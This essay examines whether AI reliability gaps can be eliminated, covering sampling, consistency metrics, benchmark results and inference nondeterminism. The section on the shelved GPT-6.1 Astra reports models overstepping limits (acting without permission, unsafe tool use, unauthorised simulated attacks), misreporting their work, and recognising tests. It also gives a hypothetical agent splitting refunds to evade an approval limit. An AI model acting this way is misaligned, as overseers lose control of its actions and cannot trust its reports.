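# Can reliability gaps in AI systems ever be eliminated?

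## What a reliability gap is and what it would mean to eliminate it

A reliability gap is the difference between an AI system's failure rate in a particular use and the failure rate that use can tolerate. Suppose an airline uses an AI agent, a program built around a language model, to decide a million refund requests a year. If the agent decides 99.9% of them correctly, it still makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year. There is a gap if the airline can tolerate only fewer than that. Whether engineers could ever eliminate the gap depends on which of at least four meanings of "eliminate" is intended.

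This airline is invented, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. Air Canada's public chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay damages. That chatbot only gave advice, but newer agents can issue refunds themselves. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on a simulated airline service desk, wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common breach of the rules.

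Many users have encountered such errors. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), Saffron Huang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The most common worry was unreliability, including invented facts, false citations and the work of checking. It was raised by 26.7% of users, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy. Claude also sorted the answers, each person could voice several worries, and for many people unreliability was not the main one. Still, 37% said at some point in the interview that unreliable output interferes with good decisions, and 79% of those had seen this happen.

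The general public ranks its worries differently. Anthropic (2026) also polled 51,993 Americans through the survey firm YouGov, and job loss led at 64%. The percentages from the two surveys cannot be compared because the YouGov respondents ticked worries on a list of 20, while the Claude users answered an open question. The first result is best read as describing people who already use Claude.

### How a language model produces a decision

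*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far (the context), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the context and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the text. Drawing each token at random from computed probabilities is called stochastic generation.

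A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. The model first computes a score *u* for each token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example the four scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. The probability of the least likely word, "that", falls from 0.08 at a temperature of 1 to 0.02 at 0.5, and the formula puts it at about 4 in 100 million at 0.1. It never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive.

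The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of exactly zero, so by convention that setting means always taking the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same context should then yield the same text every time, though small variations in the computing hardware can still change it. Developers seldom generate ordinary prose this way because it comes out generic and repetitive. Drawing from the unadjusted probabilities can produce strange sentences, because each odd token is rare but there are so many that one turns up fairly often. The usual compromise is to lower the temperature without setting it to zero. An airline may not have that choice, though. Rabanser and colleagues note that customers cannot set a temperature for models trained to reason at length before they answer.

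Software around the model turns it into an agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes tool-using agents as systems that retrieve information, call other software, track their progress, plan sequences of actions and change things in the world. For the refund agent, the context begins with the airline's policy, a list of available commands and the customer's message. The model generates tokens that spell out a command, such as one to look up a booking. The surrounding program recognises the command, runs it on the airline's database and adds the result to the context. The model may look up more information in the same way before it generates either a refusal or a command to pay. Every token it samples along the way stays in the context and affects the ones that follow, including those that decide the refund.

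### Reliability against a required failure rate

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, describes the conditions it covers, and comes with evidence. Calling the refund agent "99.9% reliable" means little until the airline supplies all three.

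Failure can be hard to define. Some cases are clear, such as paying the wrong amount or refusing a valid claim. But Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the outcome is correct, but a fraudster who guessed a reference could get through the same way. Pan and colleagues would count this as a failure because they require an acceptable process as well as a correct result. They would count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a person. The same log of a million requests could therefore contain 1,000 failures under one definition and several thousand under another.

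Operating conditions matter as much. A rate the airline measured in quiet months may not hold in the week when a storm grounds half its flights. The evidence also goes out of date, so Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever the model, the policy, the tools or even the instructions change.

Engineers often state success rates in "nines", the number of nines in the percentage. Each additional nine divides the number of failures by ten. If the refund agent's requests are spread evenly over the year, its failure counts are as follows.

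| Success rate | In nines | Wrong decisions a year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 99.9% | three | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| 99.99% | four | 100 | 4 days |
| 99.999% | five | 10 | 5 weeks |

A small increase in a system's success rate can be a large reduction in its errors. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points to the success rate but removes 90% of the remaining errors.

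How reliable a system needs to be depends on its use. Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while a programmer who reads every suggestion before accepting it can work with a tool that is often wrong. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

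The refund agent does work alone, but its mistakes are mostly small and reversible. Suppose the airline can tolerate 2,000 wrong decisions a year because its staff put most of them right when customers complain. The tolerated failure rate is then 0.2%, the actual rate is 0.1%, and there is no gap. If the airline could tolerate only 100, the tolerated rate would be 0.01% and the gap 0.09 percentage points, or 900 decisions a year. Nothing about the agent differs between the two cases. (A high average score on a test, which measures capability, does not settle the matter either, because it leaves out such things as whether the agent succeeds every time on the same request.)

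### Four meanings of "eliminated"

The strictest standard is *zero error*, meaning no wrong output on any possible input, including messages that no customer has sent yet. One wrong output rules it out, so the refund agent, which fails on 1,000 of its million requests a year, doesn't meet it. Even a year without a mistake would not establish zero error, because a million requests are a tiny share of the possible messages.

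*Vanishing error* is a claim about what further work can achieve. Error vanishes on a given distribution of inputs, such as the mix of refund requests that the airline received last year, if for every failure rate ε above zero, engineers can build a version of the agent that fails less often than ε. Whether this holds depends on the trend over successive versions, not on today's 99.9%. If each new version makes half as many wrong decisions a year as the one before, the count falls from 1,000 to 500, then 250, and reaches about one after ten halvings. If the halving could continue without end, error would vanish, although no version would ever reach zero. If the count instead stuck at 300 whatever the engineers tried, that would be a floor, and error could not vanish.

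*Adequate reliability* is a much lower standard. It requires only that the failure rate in a particular use be below the maximum acceptable for that use. The airline that can tolerate 2,000 wrong decisions already meets this standard. An airline can also meet it without changing the model. It might require a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500, which would stop some of the costliest mistakes, or make complaints easier to file, so that more mistakes are easy to undo and it can tolerate more of them.

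*Adequate reliability everywhere* means adequate reliability in every use at once, including uses that people add later. Suppose the airline connects its refund agent to rebooking. A wrong cancellation can strand a passenger, and nobody can reverse it once the aircraft has left, so the airline tolerates only 10 errors in a million. At its present failure rate, the agent would make 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. Its failure rate could easily be higher for rebooking, because the requests are different. The same agent is therefore adequate for refunds and inadequate for rebooking, though it makes errors in both. The gap in rebooking existed before anyone thought of using the agent there, but it didn't matter until the airline decided to do so.

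Some of these meanings imply others. Zero error would bring adequate reliability everywhere, provided that every use tolerates some failure and that a wrong output is the only way to fail. Vanishing error on the airline's mix of refund requests would let engineers reach adequate reliability for refunds with enough work, as long as the mix did not change. It would not guarantee the same for rebooking, which has its own mix of requests. The reverse implications do not hold, so a proof that zero error is impossible would not show that adequate reliability for refunds is impossible.

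### Two claims about permanence

People who hold that some shortfall is permanent rely mainly on two claims, one of which is that generation is stochastic. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. Supporters conclude that a system that samples its outputs will eventually produce a wrong one, however good the model becomes. Critics respond that chance does no harm where nearly all the probability lies on acceptable outputs, and that developers can turn sampling off.

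This dispute matters most for zero error, because even a small chance of a wrong refund rules out the claim that the system will never issue one. Knowing that the chance exists doesn't tell us how small it can get, which matters for vanishing error, or whether the airline would notice.

The other claim is that the uses of these systems are too many and too varied. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to average its failure rate. Even the refund desk can get unexpected requests. A customer may ask about a ticket that a partner airline issued, attach a hospital letter in a language the airline never tested, or turn a refund request into a rebooking halfway through. Supporters conclude that some gap will always remain because people will keep finding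 new uses faster than engineers can make the system adequate for them. Critics conclude that a capable enough model would also be competent in new uses, and that an airline that wants a dependable refund agent can confine it to refunds.

Confinement is a good answer if the goal is adequate reliability in one use, but it can't provide adequate reliability everywhere because it works by giving up the other uses. A more ambitious answer is to make models more capable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that was always right would be reliable, but they expect models to fall well short of that on realistic tasks for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers keep designing harder tasks.

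## Capability and reliability as separate quantities

Tests of AI agents usually report one number, the average share of tasks an agent completes. That average measures capability, but two agents with the same average can be very different to work with.

Suppose an airline tests two AI refund agents on 100 sample requests, and each decides 60% of them correctly. One, the steady agent, always gets the same 60 requests right and the other 40 wrong. The other, the erratic agent, has a 60% chance of getting any request right on each try. An airline would require far higher accuracy, but a low figure makes the difference between the agents easier to see.

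### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures tell these agents apart. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers average each measure over all the tasks. For the steady agent, p is 1 on 60 requests and 0 on the other 40, so both measures stay at 60% however many attempts it makes. For the erratic agent, p is 0.6 on every request, so the gap between the two measures grows quickly as it makes more attempts.

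| Attempts (k) | Steady agent, both measures | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |

Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can generate five versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests should prefer the erratic agent, because it solves almost every task within five attempts. The airline can't do this, because each customer gets one decision. If five customers make identical valid claims, the erratic agent decides all five correctly about one time in 13. Pan and colleagues recommend for this kind of reason that testers report how often an agent succeeds on all of k attempts.

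The two agents are the extreme cases. Any agent that averages 60% on single attempts has a pass^5 between 7.8% and 60%, and the exact value cannot be calculated from the average alone. The range shrinks as the average rises, and for an agent that averages 99.9%, it is only 99.5% to 99.9%.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is one part of reliability. In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. They found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve measures of these for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1 (best).

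Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each of T tasks several times and record p̂ₜ, the share of runs on task t that succeed. The score is

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

The term in brackets is 1 if the agent always succeeds, −1 if it always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Its square is therefore 1 when the outcome never varies and 0 when success and failure are equally likely. The steady agent scores 1 on every request, including the 40 it always gets wrong. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 over a large number of runs.

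Over five runs, which is what the Princeton group used, the erratic agent would score 0.23 on average. It succeeds five times out of five on some requests by luck, and those requests look more settled than they are. Even a pure coin-tosser would average 0.2 over five runs, so low scores in the experiment are somewhat flattering. (An earlier preprint also contained a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency, so scores quoted from it may be wrong.)

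Other consistency measures compare the types of action an agent takes, their order and the resources it uses. An agent might use 1,000 tokens on a request one day and 50,000 on an identical request the next, which makes it hard to budget for even if both answers are right.

Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when conditions change. Each measure is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% when they are rephrased, its robustness to rephrasing is 0.75. The same calculation applies to faults in the agent's tools and to harmless format changes, such as a new date format in a database.

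Predictability is whether users can tell from an agent's stated confidence when it will fail. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reports bugs with 90% confidence but is right about only 55% of them, so a team that trusts it blocks dozens of sound changes. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. Its score is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

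An agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of its mistakes. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't discriminate between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail. An airline that wants to pass doubtful refunds to its staff needs that discrimination. Inconsistency makes discrimination harder, since nobody could predict which requests the erratic agent would get wrong.

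Safety here means only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task (compliance) and how much harm the violations do (severity). Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. The researchers average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but keep safety out of it, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get a good average.

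### The test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model worked through two sets of tasks:

- GAIA, a test for general assistants, supplied 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly.
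- τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, supplied 26 airline tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The full airline set has 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in 24 of them.

Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding. They then changed the conditions by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also made tools fail at random and altered the names and formats of the data that tools returned. After finishing a task, each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

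Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose much less. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

Calibration and compliance improved the most. Older models often gave high confidence to wrong answers, while the confidence of recent models, particularly Claude models, was closer to their actual success rates. But overconfidence remained severe on the airline tasks and had begun to decline only in the newer Claude models. Recent models also broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity.

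Outcome consistency barely improved and was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They chose similar types of action each time but carried them out in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign of unstable planning.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, was also disappointing. It improved on τ-bench from a very low level, but most models still could not tell which of their answers were right. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had even a modest ability to do so. On GAIA most models had some ability, but recent ones were no better than their predecessors and a few were worse.

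Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. The consistency formula may also explain some of the difference, because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues use this second explanation for a related result, that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

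Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with tool faults, but the test was probably mild. The software gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before passing an error to the agent. Only about one fault in ten would reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls.

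Rephrasing caused more trouble. Most leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. An airline agent has few valid commands, so a slight misreading may still lead to the right one. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

The better results on τ-bench are encouraging if "eliminated" means adequate reliability in one confined use, such as a refund desk. Adequate reliability everywhere would have to include open-ended work, which GAIA resembles more closely, and progress on GAIA was slowest. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule, however, and one of them had only 26 tasks.

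The experiment has other limits. The researchers used a single agent program for each benchmark, and a different program around the same model might produce different results. They also ran the reasoning models on the providers' default settings, because users cannot set the temperature of those models. Some of the reasoning models' inconsistency may therefore come from random sampling that the other models did not do. Rabanser and colleagues class four of the seven models released since November 2025 as reasoning models, compared with one of the five from 2024. The flat trend in consistency may partly reflect the larger share of reasoning models.

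Faulty marking is a less likely explanation. When the researchers dropped the 24 flawed airline tasks, accuracy rose for all the models, but consistency did not reliably improve. Predictability rose for almost all the models, since a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

### Whether enough capability brings reliability with it

Two imperfect models with the same average accuracy can fail in very different ways. The airline could learn which 40 requests the steady agent gets wrong and send that kind to its staff, but the erratic agent has no fixed set of failures to learn. Some critics think it is unnecessary to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but only for a model that is never wrong. Such a model would complete every task on every run, and it could claim complete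 confidence each time and be right.

I think the reply is stronger for some measures than for others.

High accuracy sets a high minimum for consistency. An agent that averages 99.9% accuracy cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.996, however its failures are spread. The minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.04 at 60%. Accuracy sets no such minimum for discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct decisions from its mistakes. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million refund decisions can be just as confident in those mistakes as in the rest, in which case the airline could not use confidence to identify them. Violations can also become rarer without becoming less severe.

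Rabanser and colleagues expect that ever harder benchmarks will keep models short of perfect accuracy. That is reasonable if the goal is adequate reliability in every use, since people also keep finding harder uses. It has little bearing on the airline's refund desk, where new benchmarks don't make requests harder. Accuracy there might rise until the failure rate is below what the airline tolerates, and the critics would then be right for practical purposes. The τ-bench results give the critics some support, because reliability on those tasks rose along with accuracy.

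### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A new version of a model can also be more capable but less reliable than the last. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in internal tests the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

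The improvement and the decline may be connected. OpenAI had made progress on what it calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. Some obstacles are intentional limits on what an agent may do. If a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval, an agent should stop and ask, but a very persistent one might issue two smaller refunds instead. It would still pass a test that checked only whether the customer received the right amount.

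OpenAI had reported good results on scope for the previous version. Its launch announcement from earlier that September, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so its perfect score on OpenAI's test did not carry over to another test of scope.

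On 17 November 2026, about seven weeks after the news of the shelving, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on the new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are now available to paying customers. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* names GPT-6 Astra as the previous Astra model, so OpenAI apparently never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

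The new models seem to have reversed much of the earlier decline. According to a system card passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. However, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, so part of the problem with honest reporting remained. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests that it recognises, it will fail more often in use than in testing.

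## Whether randomness in generation causes failure

The argument that stochastic generation makes failure permanent has four steps:

1. Sampling gives every token a positive probability.
2. Every wrong output is a sequence of tokens, so it has a positive probability too.
3. Anything with a positive probability happens eventually, so an error is certain over enough uses.
4. The reliability gap is therefore permanent.

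### From positive probability to a permanent gap

Plain sampling gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero, but developers can choose tokens in other ways. Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, always picks the most probable token. Truncated decoding removes the least likely tokens, then samples from the rest. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

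In the textbook's four-word example, top-k with k = 2 keeps only "all" and "the", and rescales their probabilities from 0.44 and 0.33 to 0.57 and 0.43. Top-p with p = 0.9 drops only "that", the least likely word. The model cannot produce an output that requires a dropped token, but the remaining outputs may still be wrong because a wrong token can be one of the likely ones.

Without truncation, every wrong output does have a positive probability, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, all of which are positive. Most of these products are tiny. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. But the airline's risk of getting a wrong output is the total probability of all the wrong outputs, which can be large even when each one is very unlikely.

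That total can also be very small. Suppose a refund decision comes down to one token, "approve" or "deny", and the model's score for the correct token is higher than its score for the wrong one by Δ. By the softmax formula, the chance of drawing the wrong token at temperature τ is

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ))

At a temperature of 1, each additional 2.3 points of lead divides the chance of error by about ten, which adds one nine of reliability. The table shows the results for an airline with a million such requests a year.

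| Lead of the correct token | Chance of error per request | Expected errors a year | Chance of any error in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 13.8 | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 20.7 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 27.6 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

Sampling therefore does not impose a minimum failure rate. Training may be unable to produce such a large lead on every request, but the cause would be a limit on what the model can learn, not the random draw.

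With any fixed, nonzero chance of error per request, an error becomes certain as the number of requests grows without limit. But if that chance is one in a trillion, the airline would wait a million years on average for the first error. The chance can also fall over time. If it starts at one in a billion and halves with each year's version of the agent, the expected number of errors is 0.001 in the first year, 0.0005 in the second and so on, for a total of 0.002 over all future years. The chance that the airline ever gets a wrong decision is then at most 0.2%, even though every request carries some risk.

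Even if an AI system is certain to make some errors, its reliability gap need not be permanent. For example, an airline that can tolerate 100 wrong decisions a year has no gap if its agent makes only one.

### A random procedure that is almost never wrong

Computer scientists have relied on random procedures for decades. One of the best known is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. Gary Miller devised a version without randomness in 1976, and Michael Rabin published the random version in 1980.

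To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. It picks a random number a, the base, between 2 and n − 2, and finds the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. If this remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. It also passes if repeatedly squaring the remainder modulo n gives n − 1 within s − 1 squarings. Every prime passes with every base, so a number that fails cannot be prime.

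The number 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime. Since 90 = 2 × 45, s is 1 and d is 45, and the program doesn't need to square anything. With base 2, the remainder of 2⁴⁵ is 57, so 91 fails and the program correctly reports that it is not prime. With base 10, the remainder of 10⁴⁵ is 90, so 91 passes as prime. Of the 88 possible bases, 16 (about 18%) give this wrong result.

Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the bases give the wrong result for any number that is not prime. If the program repeats the test with k independently chosen bases, such a number passes every round with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 40 rounds, that is less than 10⁻²⁴, so a computer that tested a billion non-primes every second would average at most one mistake in 38 million years. The error rate never reaches zero, but a programmer can push it below any positive level by adding rounds.

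Choosing the bases at random protects this primality test against failure. In 1995 the mathematician François Arnault published a 397-digit number that is not prime but passes the test with every base below 307. The mathematics program Maple always used the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, so it reported the number as prime. With randomly chosen bases, each round would have had at least a 75% chance of showing that the number was not prime.

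Rabin's theorem limits the chance of error for every number, but nobody has proved such a limit for a language model handling refund requests. Fresh random bases also make the test's rounds independent, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. The primality test shows only that a system can make random choices and still be extremely reliable.

### A deterministic model that is always wrong

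Maple's mistake was repeatable, and a language model without randomness can fail in the same way. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to choose the token with the higher score, even if that token is wrong. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of error from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million if the correct token's score is 6.9 higher, but raises it from 99.9% to 99.9999% if the wrong token's score is 6.9 higher. At temperature zero, the model in the second case chooses the wrong token every time.

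Turning sampling off can still raise average accuracy. Suppose the model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.9 on 90 requests and 0.2 on another ten. With sampling, the agent decides 83 of the 100 correctly on average. At temperature zero, it decides 90 correctly but gets the other ten wrong on every run, so a customer who asks again gets the same refusal.

Developers can also make the sampling itself repeatable. The program draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the same seed produces the same text if the model, context and computing conditions are also the same. Fixing the seed makes the refund agent deterministic without changing its probabilities. Over many different requests, it would make about as many mistakes as before.

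A mistake that is the same every time is easier to diagnose because engineers can reproduce it. However, *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, a commentary published on Substack, argues that users are less likely to notice such a mistake. That is plausible, but the commentary gives no data for it.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee the same output twice for the same prompt. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

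The underlying cause is rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The total can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. When Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, he got 102 different totals.

The order of the arithmetic can change between identical requests mainly because the number of other users changes. A server groups the requests it receives into batches, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The refund agent's scores can therefore differ slightly between a quiet morning and a storm, even for an identical request. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, in which the order could depend on which processor core finishes first,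 but multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To test them, it generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", using Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The standard kernels produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

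The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had not yet put much work into making them faster.

The first difference between the answers was not an error, since Queens is part of New York City and both birthplaces are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that rounding changes the chosen token only if its effect is larger than the gap between the two most probable tokens, and that even then the answer may be just as correct. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters most where no token is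 clearly the most probable.

Such cases can be common enough to affect test results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against fully deterministic models, cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Agents' behavior also varies for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A booking record may change between two runs, or a lookup may time out, and neither a fixed seed nor a better kernel prevents that.

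### How much of the observed failure is chance

Repeated attempts at the same task give some idea of how much chance matters. METR, a research non-profit, tests AI systems on 228 software tasks and usually runs each system several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results for 26 systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the system either succeeded every time or failed every time. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

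The 60% depends not only on independence but also on a statistical model in which the chance of success depends only on which system is running and how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a system solves half of all one-hour tasks. The statistical model gives it a 50% chance on each, so four runs on the same task would all agree only one time in eight. But the system might instead always solve half of these tasks and never solve the rest. Its average would be the same, but the four runs would always agree.

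High unanimity is therefore expected if some tasks are harder for a system than others of the same length. Runs launched together might also agree because they share a cause, such as a fault on the same server. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared runs launched together with runs launched at different times and found no clear difference in how often they agreed. But the test was weak, detecting a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time in simulations.

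The 83% is a share of sets of runs, not of failures, so it doesn't show that chance accounts for only 17% of failures. Some sets are unanimous by luck, since a system with a 90% chance of completing a task will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time. Many sets would also be unanimous under almost any theory because the task is far too easy or far too hard for the system, which is why even the independent model predicts that 60% of sets will be unanimous.

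The same fact helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested. A unanimous set scores 1 on their measure, so METR's sets would average at least 0.83. But METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours, and its systems range from very weak to very strong, so the outcome is predictable for many pairings of system and task. Rabanser and colleagues probably used tasks closer to the limit of what their models could do, where outcomes vary most.

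METR's data also contain plenty of inconsistency near that limit. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026) that compares each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with the length at which it has a 50% chance of completing a task four times in a row. The second length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, so it would be about 50 minutes for a system with a two-hour horizon.

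If systems always solved some tasks and never solved others, the two lengths would be equal. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for a system, the curves Zhao fitted imply that the four-run length would be at least five times shorter for 19 of the 20 models in METR's newer data. The measured ratio lies between these extremes, so both the task and variation between runs affect the outcome.

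### Useful randomness and what remains of the argument

Randomness is useful when someone can check the results. For example, a programmer can ask the erratic agent for five versions of a program and test each one. At temperature zero, the agent would write essentially the same program five times, so if the first failed, the rest would too. The airline benefits less, although it could have the agent decide each refund several times and use the majority decision.

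Training also needs varied attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a problem, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the answers were identical, there would be no difference in scores to learn from.

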